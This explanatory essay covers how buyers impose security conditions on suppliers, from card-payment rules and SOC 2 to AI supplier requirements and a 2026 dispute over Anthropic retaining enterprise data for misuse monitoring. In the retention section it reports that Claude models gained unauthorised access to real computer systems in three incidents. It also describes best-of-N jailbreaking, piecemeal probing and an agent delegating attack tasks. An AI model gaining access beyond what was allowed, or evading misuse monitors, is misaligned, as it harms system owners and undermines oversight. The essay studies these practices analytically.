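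Merchants have objected to this arrangement. Constantine Cannon (2017), a law firm, complained in an article apparently written in 2009 that Visa and MasterCard had made themselves "prosecutor, judge, and jury". The networks' fines could come straight out of the money a merchant was due from card sales. Schneier (2012), in *PCI Lawsuit*, reported the first known legal challenge to the system. The merchants, named McComb, alleged that they had no meaningful chance to dispute claims before losing the money. They depended on the bank and the networks that had taken it, whereas a supplier unhappy with a government's rules can usually appeal to someone independent of the government.

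Park and Hastings worry instead that banks are too lenient. The acquiring bank monitors the merchant but also earns money from it, and may lose the account if it is strict. They recommend an independent monitor, and would rather publish the names of firms that fail than raise fines so high that businesses stop accepting cards.

### Compliance between annual assessments

The best public figures come from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*. Verizon sells security assessments, so it has unusual data but also a reason to stress how hard compliance is. The figures come from interim checks, which assessors carry out some months before a company's annual assessment. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment, so the interim checks show whether they kept their protections in place between annual assessments.

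| Year | Companies with every required control in place | Average share of controls not in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

So in most years, at least half of the companies had fallen out of compliance since they last passed. Earlier interim failure rates were even higher, at 92.5 percent in Verizon's 2013 report, 88.9 percent in 2014 and 80 percent in 2015, according to Digital Transactions. Compliance therefore improved for several years and then mostly declined.

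The right-hand column is more encouraging, because the average company was missing slightly fewer of its controls in 2023 than in 2016, even though the share of fully compliant companies fell by about three quarters. A company fails if it misses a single control. A company with only 42 controls, each with an independent 4.5 percent chance of being out of place, would have all of them in place about 14 percent of the time (0.955^42 ≈ 0.14). Real lapses tend to cluster, but the calculation shows how a low pass rate can coexist with fairly good practice. Fairly good practice may still leave a company exposed, since an attacker may need only one gap.

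The samples are also small. Verizon's percentages for the twelve requirements are consistent with samples of about 63 companies in 2023 and 34 in 2022, so the 14.3 percent is probably nine companies. Verizon attributes part of the 2023 drop to work on a new version of the standard, which has 64 new requirements by Verizon's (2023) count.

Park and Hastings's success rates don't show whether a law would have done better than PCI DSS, because the rates for PCI DSS and for laws are calculated differently. The PCI DSS rate, 32 percent, comes from assessors' checks. For the US health privacy law HIPAA (92 percent) and European data protection law (87 percent), Park and Hastings divide the number of penalties by the number of organisations, multiply the result by 10,000 and subtract it from one. Under that formula, a law scores 100 percent if its regulator never fines anybody.

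There is less evidence on breaches. According to eWeek, Verizon found in 2018 that 8.4 percent of organisations with a confirmed card-data breach had met the requirement to track and monitor access at the time. At the 2023 interim checks, 60.3 percent of companies met it. The gap suggests that monitoring helps, though investigators probably look harder after a breach than assessors do on a routine visit. Neither figure shows how many of the breached organisations had previously passed an assessment.

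Certificates can also be wrong when they are issued. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes independent tests of the tools that scan merchants' networks from outside for weaknesses. Some scanners failed to detect known vulnerabilities consistently, so some companies with serious unresolved weaknesses received certificates.

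### What a SOC 2 report tells a buyer

Businesses often ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses the supplier's controls over its information systems. Controls are procedures and technical measures, such as cancelling a departing employee's passwords. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for the assessment. The supplier chooses its own controls to meet them, and chooses and pays the accountant.

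SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the controls have a suitable design on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often between six months and a year. Neither type guarantees that attackers can't get in, and neither covers systems that the supplier left out of the audit. An AI developer's report might show that it controls who can read customers' prompts, but it would not normally reveal whether the developer had tested its model for dangerous abilities. (Certificates written for AI are a separate matter.)

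Some customers require a SOC 2 report before they buy software. During New York's Tech Week in June 2026, the compliance company Scytale paid for billboards and an LED truck to remind start-ups that customers would ask for SOC 2 (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*). Scytale sells help with compliance, so it has reason to exaggerate its claim that AI start-ups are losing deals, but the campaign would make little sense if buyers didn't ask for the report.

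A requirement of this kind gives a supplier a reason to get the report as cheaply and quickly as possible. Buyers may not notice whether the work was thorough, since few of them read the whole report, according to Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*. Early in 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers, published *Delve*, which accused the compliance start-up Delve of fabricating evidence and writing conclusions that auditors then signed. The group alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it had examined were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

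Delve's founders deny the allegations and called them a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selective screenshots, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, but that does not prove fraud, and the case is weaker evidence than the scanner tests. It does point to a problem for any buyer, who normally sees one report from each supplier and so has little chance of noticing that hundreds of suppliers have almost the same one. The former customers found the alleged pattern by comparing notes and examining a leaked spreadsheet.

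AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) describes a programme in which another firm reviews each member practice once every three years. Lema AI, which sells software for managing supplier risk, points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first review. It also describes an AICPA notice promising action against members if auditors who worked with a compliance vendor are found to have broken professional standards. In May 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* linked the need for closer review to the growing volume of SOC 2 work.

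### JPMorgan's open letter

On 26 April 2025 Patrick Opet, chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, appealed to the bank's software suppliers in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). He wrote that incidents at suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to cut off some compromised providers and spend heavily on limiting the damage.

Opet was mainly concerned with software as a service, which a supplier runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. He complained that suppliers often offer software only this way, so customers have to rely on a small group of leading providers. An attack on one provider can spread to all its customers. He also blamed competition, which leads suppliers to rush out new features before making them secure.

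He asked suppliers to give security at least as much priority as new products, switch on protections by default, and be open about risks. He wanted "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" instead of reliance on annual compliance checks. He was also worried about how suppliers connect their products to a customer's internal systems. He gave the example of an AI calendar service with permission to read company email, where attackers who compromise the service can read the email too. He argued that the best way to start was for customers to reject such connections until suppliers offer something better.

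Some accounts credit JPMorgan with much more than Opet's letter contains. *Infrastructure for Trust* (2025), by the British trade association techUK, claimed that the bank now required suppliers to document their AI systems' training data, development, fairness assessments and monitoring. The letter contains no such requirement. It mentions AI as an example and as something that makes existing risks spread faster. The paper also quotes Opet as predicting that companies that prioritise security will "emerge as leaders", but that sentence isn't in the letter.

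The letter includes no deadline or penalty. It doesn't make any of these improvements a stated condition of doing business with the bank, although JPMorgan's contracts may well contain their own conditions. It also gives no measure of success, so it would be difficult to tell whether a supplier had done what Opet asked.

Two security consultants at the firm Reversec, responding to the letter in Computer Weekly's *Current SaaS delivery model a risk management nightmare, says CISO*, were more specific. They said many suppliers charge extra for single sign-on, which lets a customer manage all its employees' logins in one place, and for detailed logs of who did what. A buyer could write both into a contract and check them without visiting the supplier. Mark Townsend of the start-up AcceleTrex preferred Opet's broad approach because he thought very prescriptive demands would give suppliers an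 easy way out.

### What gave the card rules force

Mitch and colleagues compared PCI DSS with US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health records and government data. They found that compliance was lower when the body in charge, the requirements, the checks or the enforcement was weak. They could not establish which regimes produced the best security, because too little security data is public.

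Like PCI DSS, the power grid's reliability rules began as a private effort. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the electricity industry set up the council now known as NERC to promote voluntary reliability standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and NERC had no legal power to make them. It asked Congress for that power and got it in 2005. Mitch and colleagues conclude from NERC and PCI DSS that even industry-led rules depend on powers authorised by government. This is true of NERC but fits PCI DSS less well, since the card companies enforce their rules through contracts, with the courts only as a backstop.

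Contracts went further in card payments partly because someone in the system was losing money. Card fraud costs the banks that issue cards, and the networks suffer if people stop trusting cards. The lawsuit over the BJ's breach depended on whether an issuing bank could claim under Visa's contract with Fifth Third, to which it was not a party. In an abstract posted by Public Citizen, Edward Morse and Vasant Raval describe PCI DSS as private ordering in which demand for trustworthy payments gives firms a reason to invest in security, and the card companies add fines. One business could charge another for what would otherwise have been an externality. Food companies had no similar loss to recover, because it cost them nothing when a farmer kept hens in cages.

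Whoever bears the losses also needs the power to exclude companies that don't comply, which the card networks have and JPMorgan largely lacks. The bank pays when a supplier's security fails, and it is an enormous customer, but by Opet's account it can't easily buy elsewhere. A supplier without a SOC 2 report may also be shut out of a sale. The weakness of SOC 2 is that the supplier pays the auditor and mainly needs a clean report.

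Finally, an assessor has to be able to observe whether a company complies. In 2023, companies did best at encrypting card data in transit, at 90.5 percent, and restricting access to it, at 87.3 percent. Regular security testing came last, at 47.6 percent, as it had every year since 2014. Encryption can stay in place once set up, and an assessor can confirm it fairly quickly. Testing takes fresh effort throughout the year, and an annual visit is a poor way to enforce it. Similarly, tanker owners installed pollution-control equipment but ignored limits on what they discharged at sea.

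Self-reporting is less reliable than direct observation. The US health department at first relied largely on health care organisations to assess their own compliance with HIPAA. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department had a similar experience with its contractors. But audits need staff, and between 2010 and 2023 the number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30 percent while complaints and incidents rose.

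PCI DSS also benefits from covering businesses that all handle the same kind of data, so one detailed list of controls can apply to most of them. The council has revised the standard as technology changed, making eleven updates in 21 years by Verizon's count, whereas the US government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites unchanged for more than a decade. Security standards for AI developers are at a much earlier stage. Mitch and colleagues note that the developers' published frameworks draw on a patchwork of existing standards, including SOC 2.

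They sketch an industry consortium that would certify AI developers' security, with outside audits and a public register. They rate its chances of securing compliance as medium-low, below those of a scheme tied to government purchasing and well below those of a law. The consortium could withdraw a developer's certificate, but unless customers refused to buy from uncertified developers, the main penalty would be damage to the developer's reputation.

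## What companies now require of their AI suppliers

Some large buyers have added AI requirements to the security and privacy conditions they set for software suppliers. Microsoft, for example, publishes its conditions and stops buying from suppliers that don't meet them.

### Microsoft's rules for its own suppliers

Microsoft develops and sells AI, but it also buys from companies that use AI in their work for it. Its supplier programme covers every supplier worldwide that uses AI systems in that work or handles personal or confidential data, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page. Microsoft added the first AI section to the programme's rulebook in version 10, in late 2024, according to *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024) by Schellman, an auditing firm that assesses suppliers under the programme. Version 12 followed in March 2026 and has 63 requirements.

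Thirteen of the 63 requirements in Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) concern AI. A supplier has to assess the risks of its AI system, monitor it, explain how it works, make someone accountable for it and report incidents to Microsoft. Sefchick (2026), in *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*, says that incidents can include harmful or false outputs and misuse as well as security breaches, and that suppliers need procedures for shutting off a feature or going back to an earlier version.

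Suppliers that refuse a buyer's requirements can lose the sale. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) gives each supplier 90 days every year to declare that it complies. If a supplier misses the deadline, its status becomes "Red", and Microsoft cannot process new purchase orders for the work the programme covers until the status returns to "Green". New suppliers can't start work until they are Green.

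Microsoft also requires suppliers of AI systems to get independent confirmation that they meet its AI requirements. As with SOC 2, the supplier chooses and pays the assessor. Microsoft accepts only a letter that shows no unresolved failures, so the supplier must correct any failure first. This gives suppliers a strong reason to fix problems, but it also gives assessors a reason to overlook them. Microsoft keeps some control because it can require assessors to hand over their testing records.

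Microsoft's latest supplier requirements, version 12, require less testing than version 11. Version 11 required suppliers to red-team their AI systems, which means having a group of testers deliberately probe them for flaws, and to deal with the weaknesses they found before deployment. It also required suppliers to identify groups of people whom the systems might harm or serve badly. Version 12 removed both requirements, according to Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026). It also deleted references to "sensitive uses" from four other AI requirements. Version 10 defined these as uses or foreseeable misuses that could, for example, injure someone or seriously affect their legal position or life opportunities.

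Schellman describes most of the changes as consolidation, and Sefchick sees a shift from a single testing requirement towards accountability throughout a system's life. Microsoft may have intended that, but "accountability" is much more open to interpretation than whether a red-team exercise took place, which an assessor can establish fairly easily.

Version 12 did add one rule that mainly protects the public. In their work for Microsoft, suppliers may not build or use AI systems that count as a "prohibited practice". The wording resembles that of the EU's AI Act, whose bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, so Microsoft was probably passing on a legal duty rather than acting before the law required it.

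Microsoft introduced its AI requirements and revised them twice in about a year and a half, much faster than most legislatures could have. It could drop the red-teaming rule just as quickly. US states' cage-free laws have taken longer to pass and have been much harder to remove.

### Certificates for AI management and AI agents

A Microsoft supplier can submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of the independent assessment of its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard published in December 2023. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) explains that it covers an organisation's policies, governance structures and management processes for AI. Accredited certification bodies check compliance.

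ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart of ISO 14001, an environmental standard. Nearly all of one group of Ford's suppliers met ISO 14001, but they did not necessarily pollute less. ISO/IEC 42001 probably has a similar weakness. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that it certifies the management system, not how an AI agent behaves. A company could follow its own procedures and still release an agent that leaks customers' data.

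A Microsoft supplier can qualify with either the certificate or a paid assessment, so it can still make the sale without the certificate. Other buyers can set their own terms.

AIUC-1 is a newer standard that covers the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Schellman, a group of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed it. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 controls in the January 2026 version:

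| Area | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 9 | Have outsiders test whether attackers can manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent offensive, biased or deceptive outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent false answers and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures that cost customers money |
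| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks |

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman. AIUC first helps the vendor find and fix gaps, then runs realistic attacks on the agent, such as trying to make it leak data. An outside auditor then reviews the evidence. Schellman was the first firm to do this work, and BSI offers a similar audit, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page. Outside testers must repeat several of the tests at least every three months. This improves on card security, where many companies fell out of compliance between annual assessments. However, Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results.

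Zeltser has more serious doubts about who controls the process. AIUC wrote the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed, because their insurance business would have to pay. That gives AIUC a reason to prevent losses that customers can claim for, but less reason to prevent harm to people who have no claim. The vendor also chooses the auditor and, since the standard doesn't define "AI agent", decides which agent to certify.

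Adoption seems to be at an early stage. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI for accountants, announced its certification in May. In August, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reported that the coding company Lovable had one too, and described procurement departments as the certification's target. The financial software company BlackLine followed in November, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). Each company was the first in its category, which suggests that few of their competitors had been certified yet.

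*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, has joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The standard could now spread faster, but it is less clear that suppliers lose sales without AIUC-1. Sigman says that customers increasingly ask vendors for proof of AI governance, but he works for Schellman, which sells suppliers AIUC-1 audits, ISO/IEC 42001 certification and Microsoft assessments. Zeltser, who mentions no such stake, wrote only that demand from buyers would be the clearest reason to get certified.

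### Questionnaires and what vendors answer

Banks and hospitals also send questionnaires to AI vendors before they buy. The answers are normally confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how much these buyers learn or how often a poor answer loses a sale. Better evidence comes from American local government, where many of the completed forms are public.

State and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023. Its standard form for vendors, the AI FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored each one on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign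 group, then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Buyers could usually learn what a product was for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on this measure. Buyers learned much less about how the vendor had built and tested the product. On training data, 22 FactSheets got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a metric. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. None of the vendors that gave results had used a publicly available dataset, so a city could not compare two products on the same test.

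The interviews help explain why. Vendors saw the FactSheet partly as an advertisement, since the coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry. They also worried that competitors would learn their methods from the registry or through public records requests. Some buyers didn't want technical detail either. One city finance specialist cared only whether the product would solve the problem.

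A vendor must submit a FactSheet to join the coalition or sell to its members, so refusing can lose it sales. Submitting a vague one seems to risk far fewer sales, because the coalition mainly checks whether the form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate. Vendors are in a similar position to egg buyers who had to announce a cage-free policy but faced little penalty for missing its deadline.

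The researchers interviewed only vendors with 200 employees or fewer, so the findings may not apply to large companies, which may have more to disclose and more lawyers advising against it. The researchers also took part in the coalition's meetings, though this doesn't seem to have softened their conclusions. They advise the coalition not to certify quality on the basis of FactSheets alone, and buyers to start with the form and follow up with audits, pilots or tests of their own.

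A government that wants to follow this advice can use IEEE 3119-2025, a 177-page standard for buying AI that the engineering association IEEE published in May 2025 (IEEE, 2025). Unlike AIUC-1, it contains instructions for the buyer. It divides a purchase into five stages: defining the problem, planning, inviting bids, evaluating the products and carrying out the contract. The evaluation can include an impact assessment.

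IEEE 3119 was written with people other than the buyer and vendor in mind. IEEE's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* refers to automated decisions that affect citizens' rights, liberties and safety. In a chapter on the standard's development, Waters and Miller discuss citizens who have no remedy when such a decision goes wrong. Waters chaired the group that wrote the standard. But a vendor can lose a sale only by refusing a condition that a buyer adopts after following IEEE 3119, not by refusing the standard itself. So far, there is little public evidence of which buyers have adopted such conditions.

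### How many of the requirements protect outsiders

Nearly all of these requirements protect the buyer. They keep its data confidential, make the product more reliable and reduce the risk of a copyright claim. Some also help other people. For example, Microsoft's suppliers must help people exercise their rights over their personal data, and AIUC-1 requires vendors to tell users when they are dealing with an AI. Buyers benefit from these rules too, since a privacy breach or a biased output can lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity.

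Microsoft's list and AIUC-1 together have 112 requirements. By a rough count, only three are mainly about harm to society at large: Microsoft's ban on prohibited practices and AIUC-1's two controls against misuse, one covering cyberattacks and the other covering catastrophic purposes such as chemical or biological weapons. The two misuse controls are easier to meet than most of the other requirements. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives their wording as "implement or document guardrails", and Zeltser confirms that documents alone can be enough.

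The next table compares the two documents on the practices that matter most for the safety of people who are neither buyers nor suppliers. The Microsoft entries are based on the titles of its requirements and on the assessors' summaries.

| Practice | Microsoft, version 12 | AIUC-1, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | None; red teaming removed | None specified; vendors test for risks they define themselves |
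| Security of model weights | No specific rule; general security rules | No specific rule; security for deployed models |
| Limits on how a developer uses its own models internally | None | None |
| Incident reports | To Microsoft | Plans for breaches and for harm to customers |
| Rules against harmful uses | Ban on prohibited practices | Guardrails against cyber and catastrophic misuse |

So the number of conditions in real contracts that require an AI developer to test for dangerous capabilities, secure its weights or limit its internal use appears to be close to zero. Microsoft's requirements bind suppliers by contract, and they include none of these. AIUC-1 is a certificate that a vendor may choose to get. The largest customers negotiate their own contracts with AI developers, and those contracts may contain more, but they are mostly confidential. (Contracts with the US government are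 a separate matter.)

Recent advice to buyers suggests they won't ask for much more soon. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) tells companies to do five things before signing an AI deal: plan for trouble at critical suppliers, make sure they can move their data elsewhere, get price caps in writing, keep control of permissions and audit records, and agree on how to measure success. All five are sensible, but any protection they gave people outside the deal would be incidental.

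The British government's AI Security Institute tests leading models for ways around their safeguards, and the business magazine Raconteur says this may have reassured buyers. The magazine advises them to keep doing their own checks, because the institute doesn't assess how a model will behave in a particular company. This is good advice for protecting the company, but it also suggests that buyers should look after their own risks and leave the public's to the government. Buyers would then add little to what regulators already do.

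### Why the conditions rarely reach the developer

Most of these conditions bind the vendor of an application, and that vendor often did not train the model inside it. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that writes up doctors' notes, which the vendor built on a large developer's model. The hospital wants the developer to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release. It has no contract with the developer, so it needs the vendor to accept a flow-down clause, which requires the vendor to put the same condition in its own contract with the developer.

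Under such a clause, the vendor would have to get the developer to promise to run the tests. The vendor would also need the right to see the results, or neither the vendor nor the hospital could tell whether the developer had kept the promise.

The vendor may be a small company that uses the model under the developer's standard terms. It can ask for a change, but the developer has little reason to rewrite its terms for one customer. If the developer refuses, the vendor has to turn down the hospital, find another model or make a promise it can't be sure of keeping. If it makes the promise, the hospital may be able to sue the vendor when something goes wrong, but the developer won't have changed its tests.

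Vendors often can't answer questions about the model behind their product. Those using models such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they had no access to details of the training data or the model's internal workings. Some used the FactSheet to explain where their responsibility ended. Several people suggested adding standard answers for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". That would save vendors some work, but someone would still have to get the answers from the developer.

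Flow-down clauses work for some purposes. Microsoft has six requirements on subcontractors, including telling Microsoft who they are, limiting the data they receive and reporting unauthorised use of it. Version 11 added a rule that suppliers must have formal data protection agreements with their subcontractors, according to RSM, another firm that advises suppliers. A vendor can meet such a rule fairly easily if the developer already offers data protection terms to all its business customers, although how long the developer may keep those customers' prompts is more contentious. A vendor can rarely obtain a promise that the developer doesn't already make.

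Card networks pass security rules down a similar chain of contracts, but they are its most powerful members. The hospital has to rely on a small vendor to pass its demand up to a developer that the vendor depends on.

AIUC-1 more modestly requires a vendor to investigate the developers whose models it uses, which doesn't depend on the developers agreeing to new terms. But the investigation covers data handling, security and regulatory compliance, not tests for dangerous capabilities. It would cover a developer's safety practices mainly where a law already required them.

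A buyer that deals directly with the developer doesn't need a flow-down clause. Microsoft offers other developers' models through its cloud service, and its AI requirements cover suppliers of large language models and general-purpose models, so they could apply to some of those developers. But a supplier with enough bargaining power could negotiate an exception, because its contract overrides a conflicting requirement if the supplier can point to the clause that replaces it (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's full contracts with these developers aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers have negotiated such clauses.

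## The 2026 dispute over keeping customers' data for safety checks

In 2026, business customers got Anthropic to change a safety practice less than three months after it began. The dispute was about zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. From 9 June, Anthropic kept all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. On 1 September, it announced a design that lets customers hold the data themselves.

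### Why Anthropic wanted 30 days of data

The rule first applied to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners and sells Fable widely, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule covered every platform that offered the models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Companies with zero-retention agreements could keep those agreements for older models, but had to turn on retention wherever they wanted to use the new ones.

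Anthropic already screened these companies' requests one at a time. Some misuse gets past this screening because no single request looks suspicious enough. In one technique, best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. The pattern is obvious to anyone who can see all the attempts together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported another example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An engineer might have good reasons to ask either question.

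Attackers also use logins stolen from Anthropic's business customers, which is hard to spot without a record of how the account normally behaves. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

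Anthropic's staff could read a stored conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used software that prevented copying, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless it needed the data for a safety investigation or was legally required to keep it. The company also promised not to train models on the data.

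### What customers objected to

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

The main difficulty for regulated companies was that an outsider might read their data. Many must follow rules on who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or non-public financial information, and those rules don't allow access by an Anthropic reviewer, however careful. A company that lets another supplier store its data may also have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts.

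Other companies worried about trade secrets. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, describes executives who feared that their methods would leak to competitors, or that AI developers would use what they learned to build rival products. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that companies "essentially pay for intelligence twice", once in money and once in the knowledge they reveal. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, gave a similar warning. Both men's companies sell AI products, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not train on business customers' data. Still, a promise not to train on its data would not reassure a company that didn't want anyone else to have a copy.

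A commenter in lebovic's developer-forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* pointed out that 30 days was a minimum, because Anthropic promised deletion by then only in "almost all cases". The commenter added that for anyone using a coding agent, "all traffic" means the entire codebase. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* called the change a huge adjustment for enterprises and noted that Anthropic alone set the scope of the models' built-in safeguards, with no real public governance.

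A consultant who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini anonymously that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule and that the industry had "totally rejected" it. Anthropic says the companies it worked with generally understood the security value of keeping data, but that many found it difficult to use models on those terms. It is unclear how many companies avoided the models altogether.

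### OpenAI's competing offer

On 19 August, 71 days after Anthropic's rule took effect, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) told customers that they could keep zero retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse across several interactions. OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic about whether the developer had to hold the conversations, but it did not dispute the need for such checks.

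Under Private Safety Processing, a customer with zero retention stores its conversations on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI would store them, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't read the conversations unless the customer shares them, for example in an appeal.

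In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, Greyhound Research chief analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted to keep enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. He thought OpenAI's design was feasible but hard to verify, and said that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

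*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the AI consultancy Convective, describes zero retention as one name for several promises, each with its own conditions. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. Businesses also need OpenAI's approval for zero retention. Without it, OpenAI keeps data from businesses using its programming interface for up to 30 days by default.

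Under its developer documentation, OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention for particular models from particular customers after written notice. Its staff may then read conversations that its systems flag, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic had applied a similar power in advance to every customer of its best models. OpenAI reserves its power for customers it has some reason to worry about, so the power's usefulness depends largely on whether the limited signals from Private Safety Processing are good enough to raise suspicion.

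OpenAI began rolling the system out on 22 September, according to Convective. By then Anthropic had changed its own policy.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the required data in their own cloud storage, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*. Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September, 84 days after the original rule took effect, and called the new design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. With all its options switched on, it works as follows:

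1. The customer's prompts and Claude's outputs go into the customer's own cloud account. They stay there for 30 days, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.
2. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who may open it and keeps its own record of access.
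3. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. These systems do process the conversations themselves, but nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read them.
4. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. It contains no prompts or responses, so the team presumably has to look up the conversations in its own storage.
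5. The customer's staff decide whether the alert is real and what to do about it.

Anthropic runs the automated checks for customers who buy from it directly. Amazon and Google run them for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, and the data never leaves that provider's environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

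Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped to design it. The discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the global financial system. Anthropic also worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eight of its members helped to define who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

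The banks seem to have got what they wanted. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, said the design gave the bank "exactly what we asked for", though Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so unhappy ones would not appear. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that Anthropic had spent hundreds of hours with customers on the alternative. JPMorgan's 2025 open letter had given its suppliers no deadline or penalty. In this dispute, the largest banks were negotiating over a specific product that Anthropic wanted to sell them, and many regulated companies found it difficult to use on the original terms.

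### What applied in the meantime

The new system was not ready on 1 September. Until it was, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later on Fable 5.2. The 30-day rule no longer applied to these customers. Anthropic still screened each of their requests in real time and could still enforce its usage policy, but it no longer kept the stored record it had called essential.

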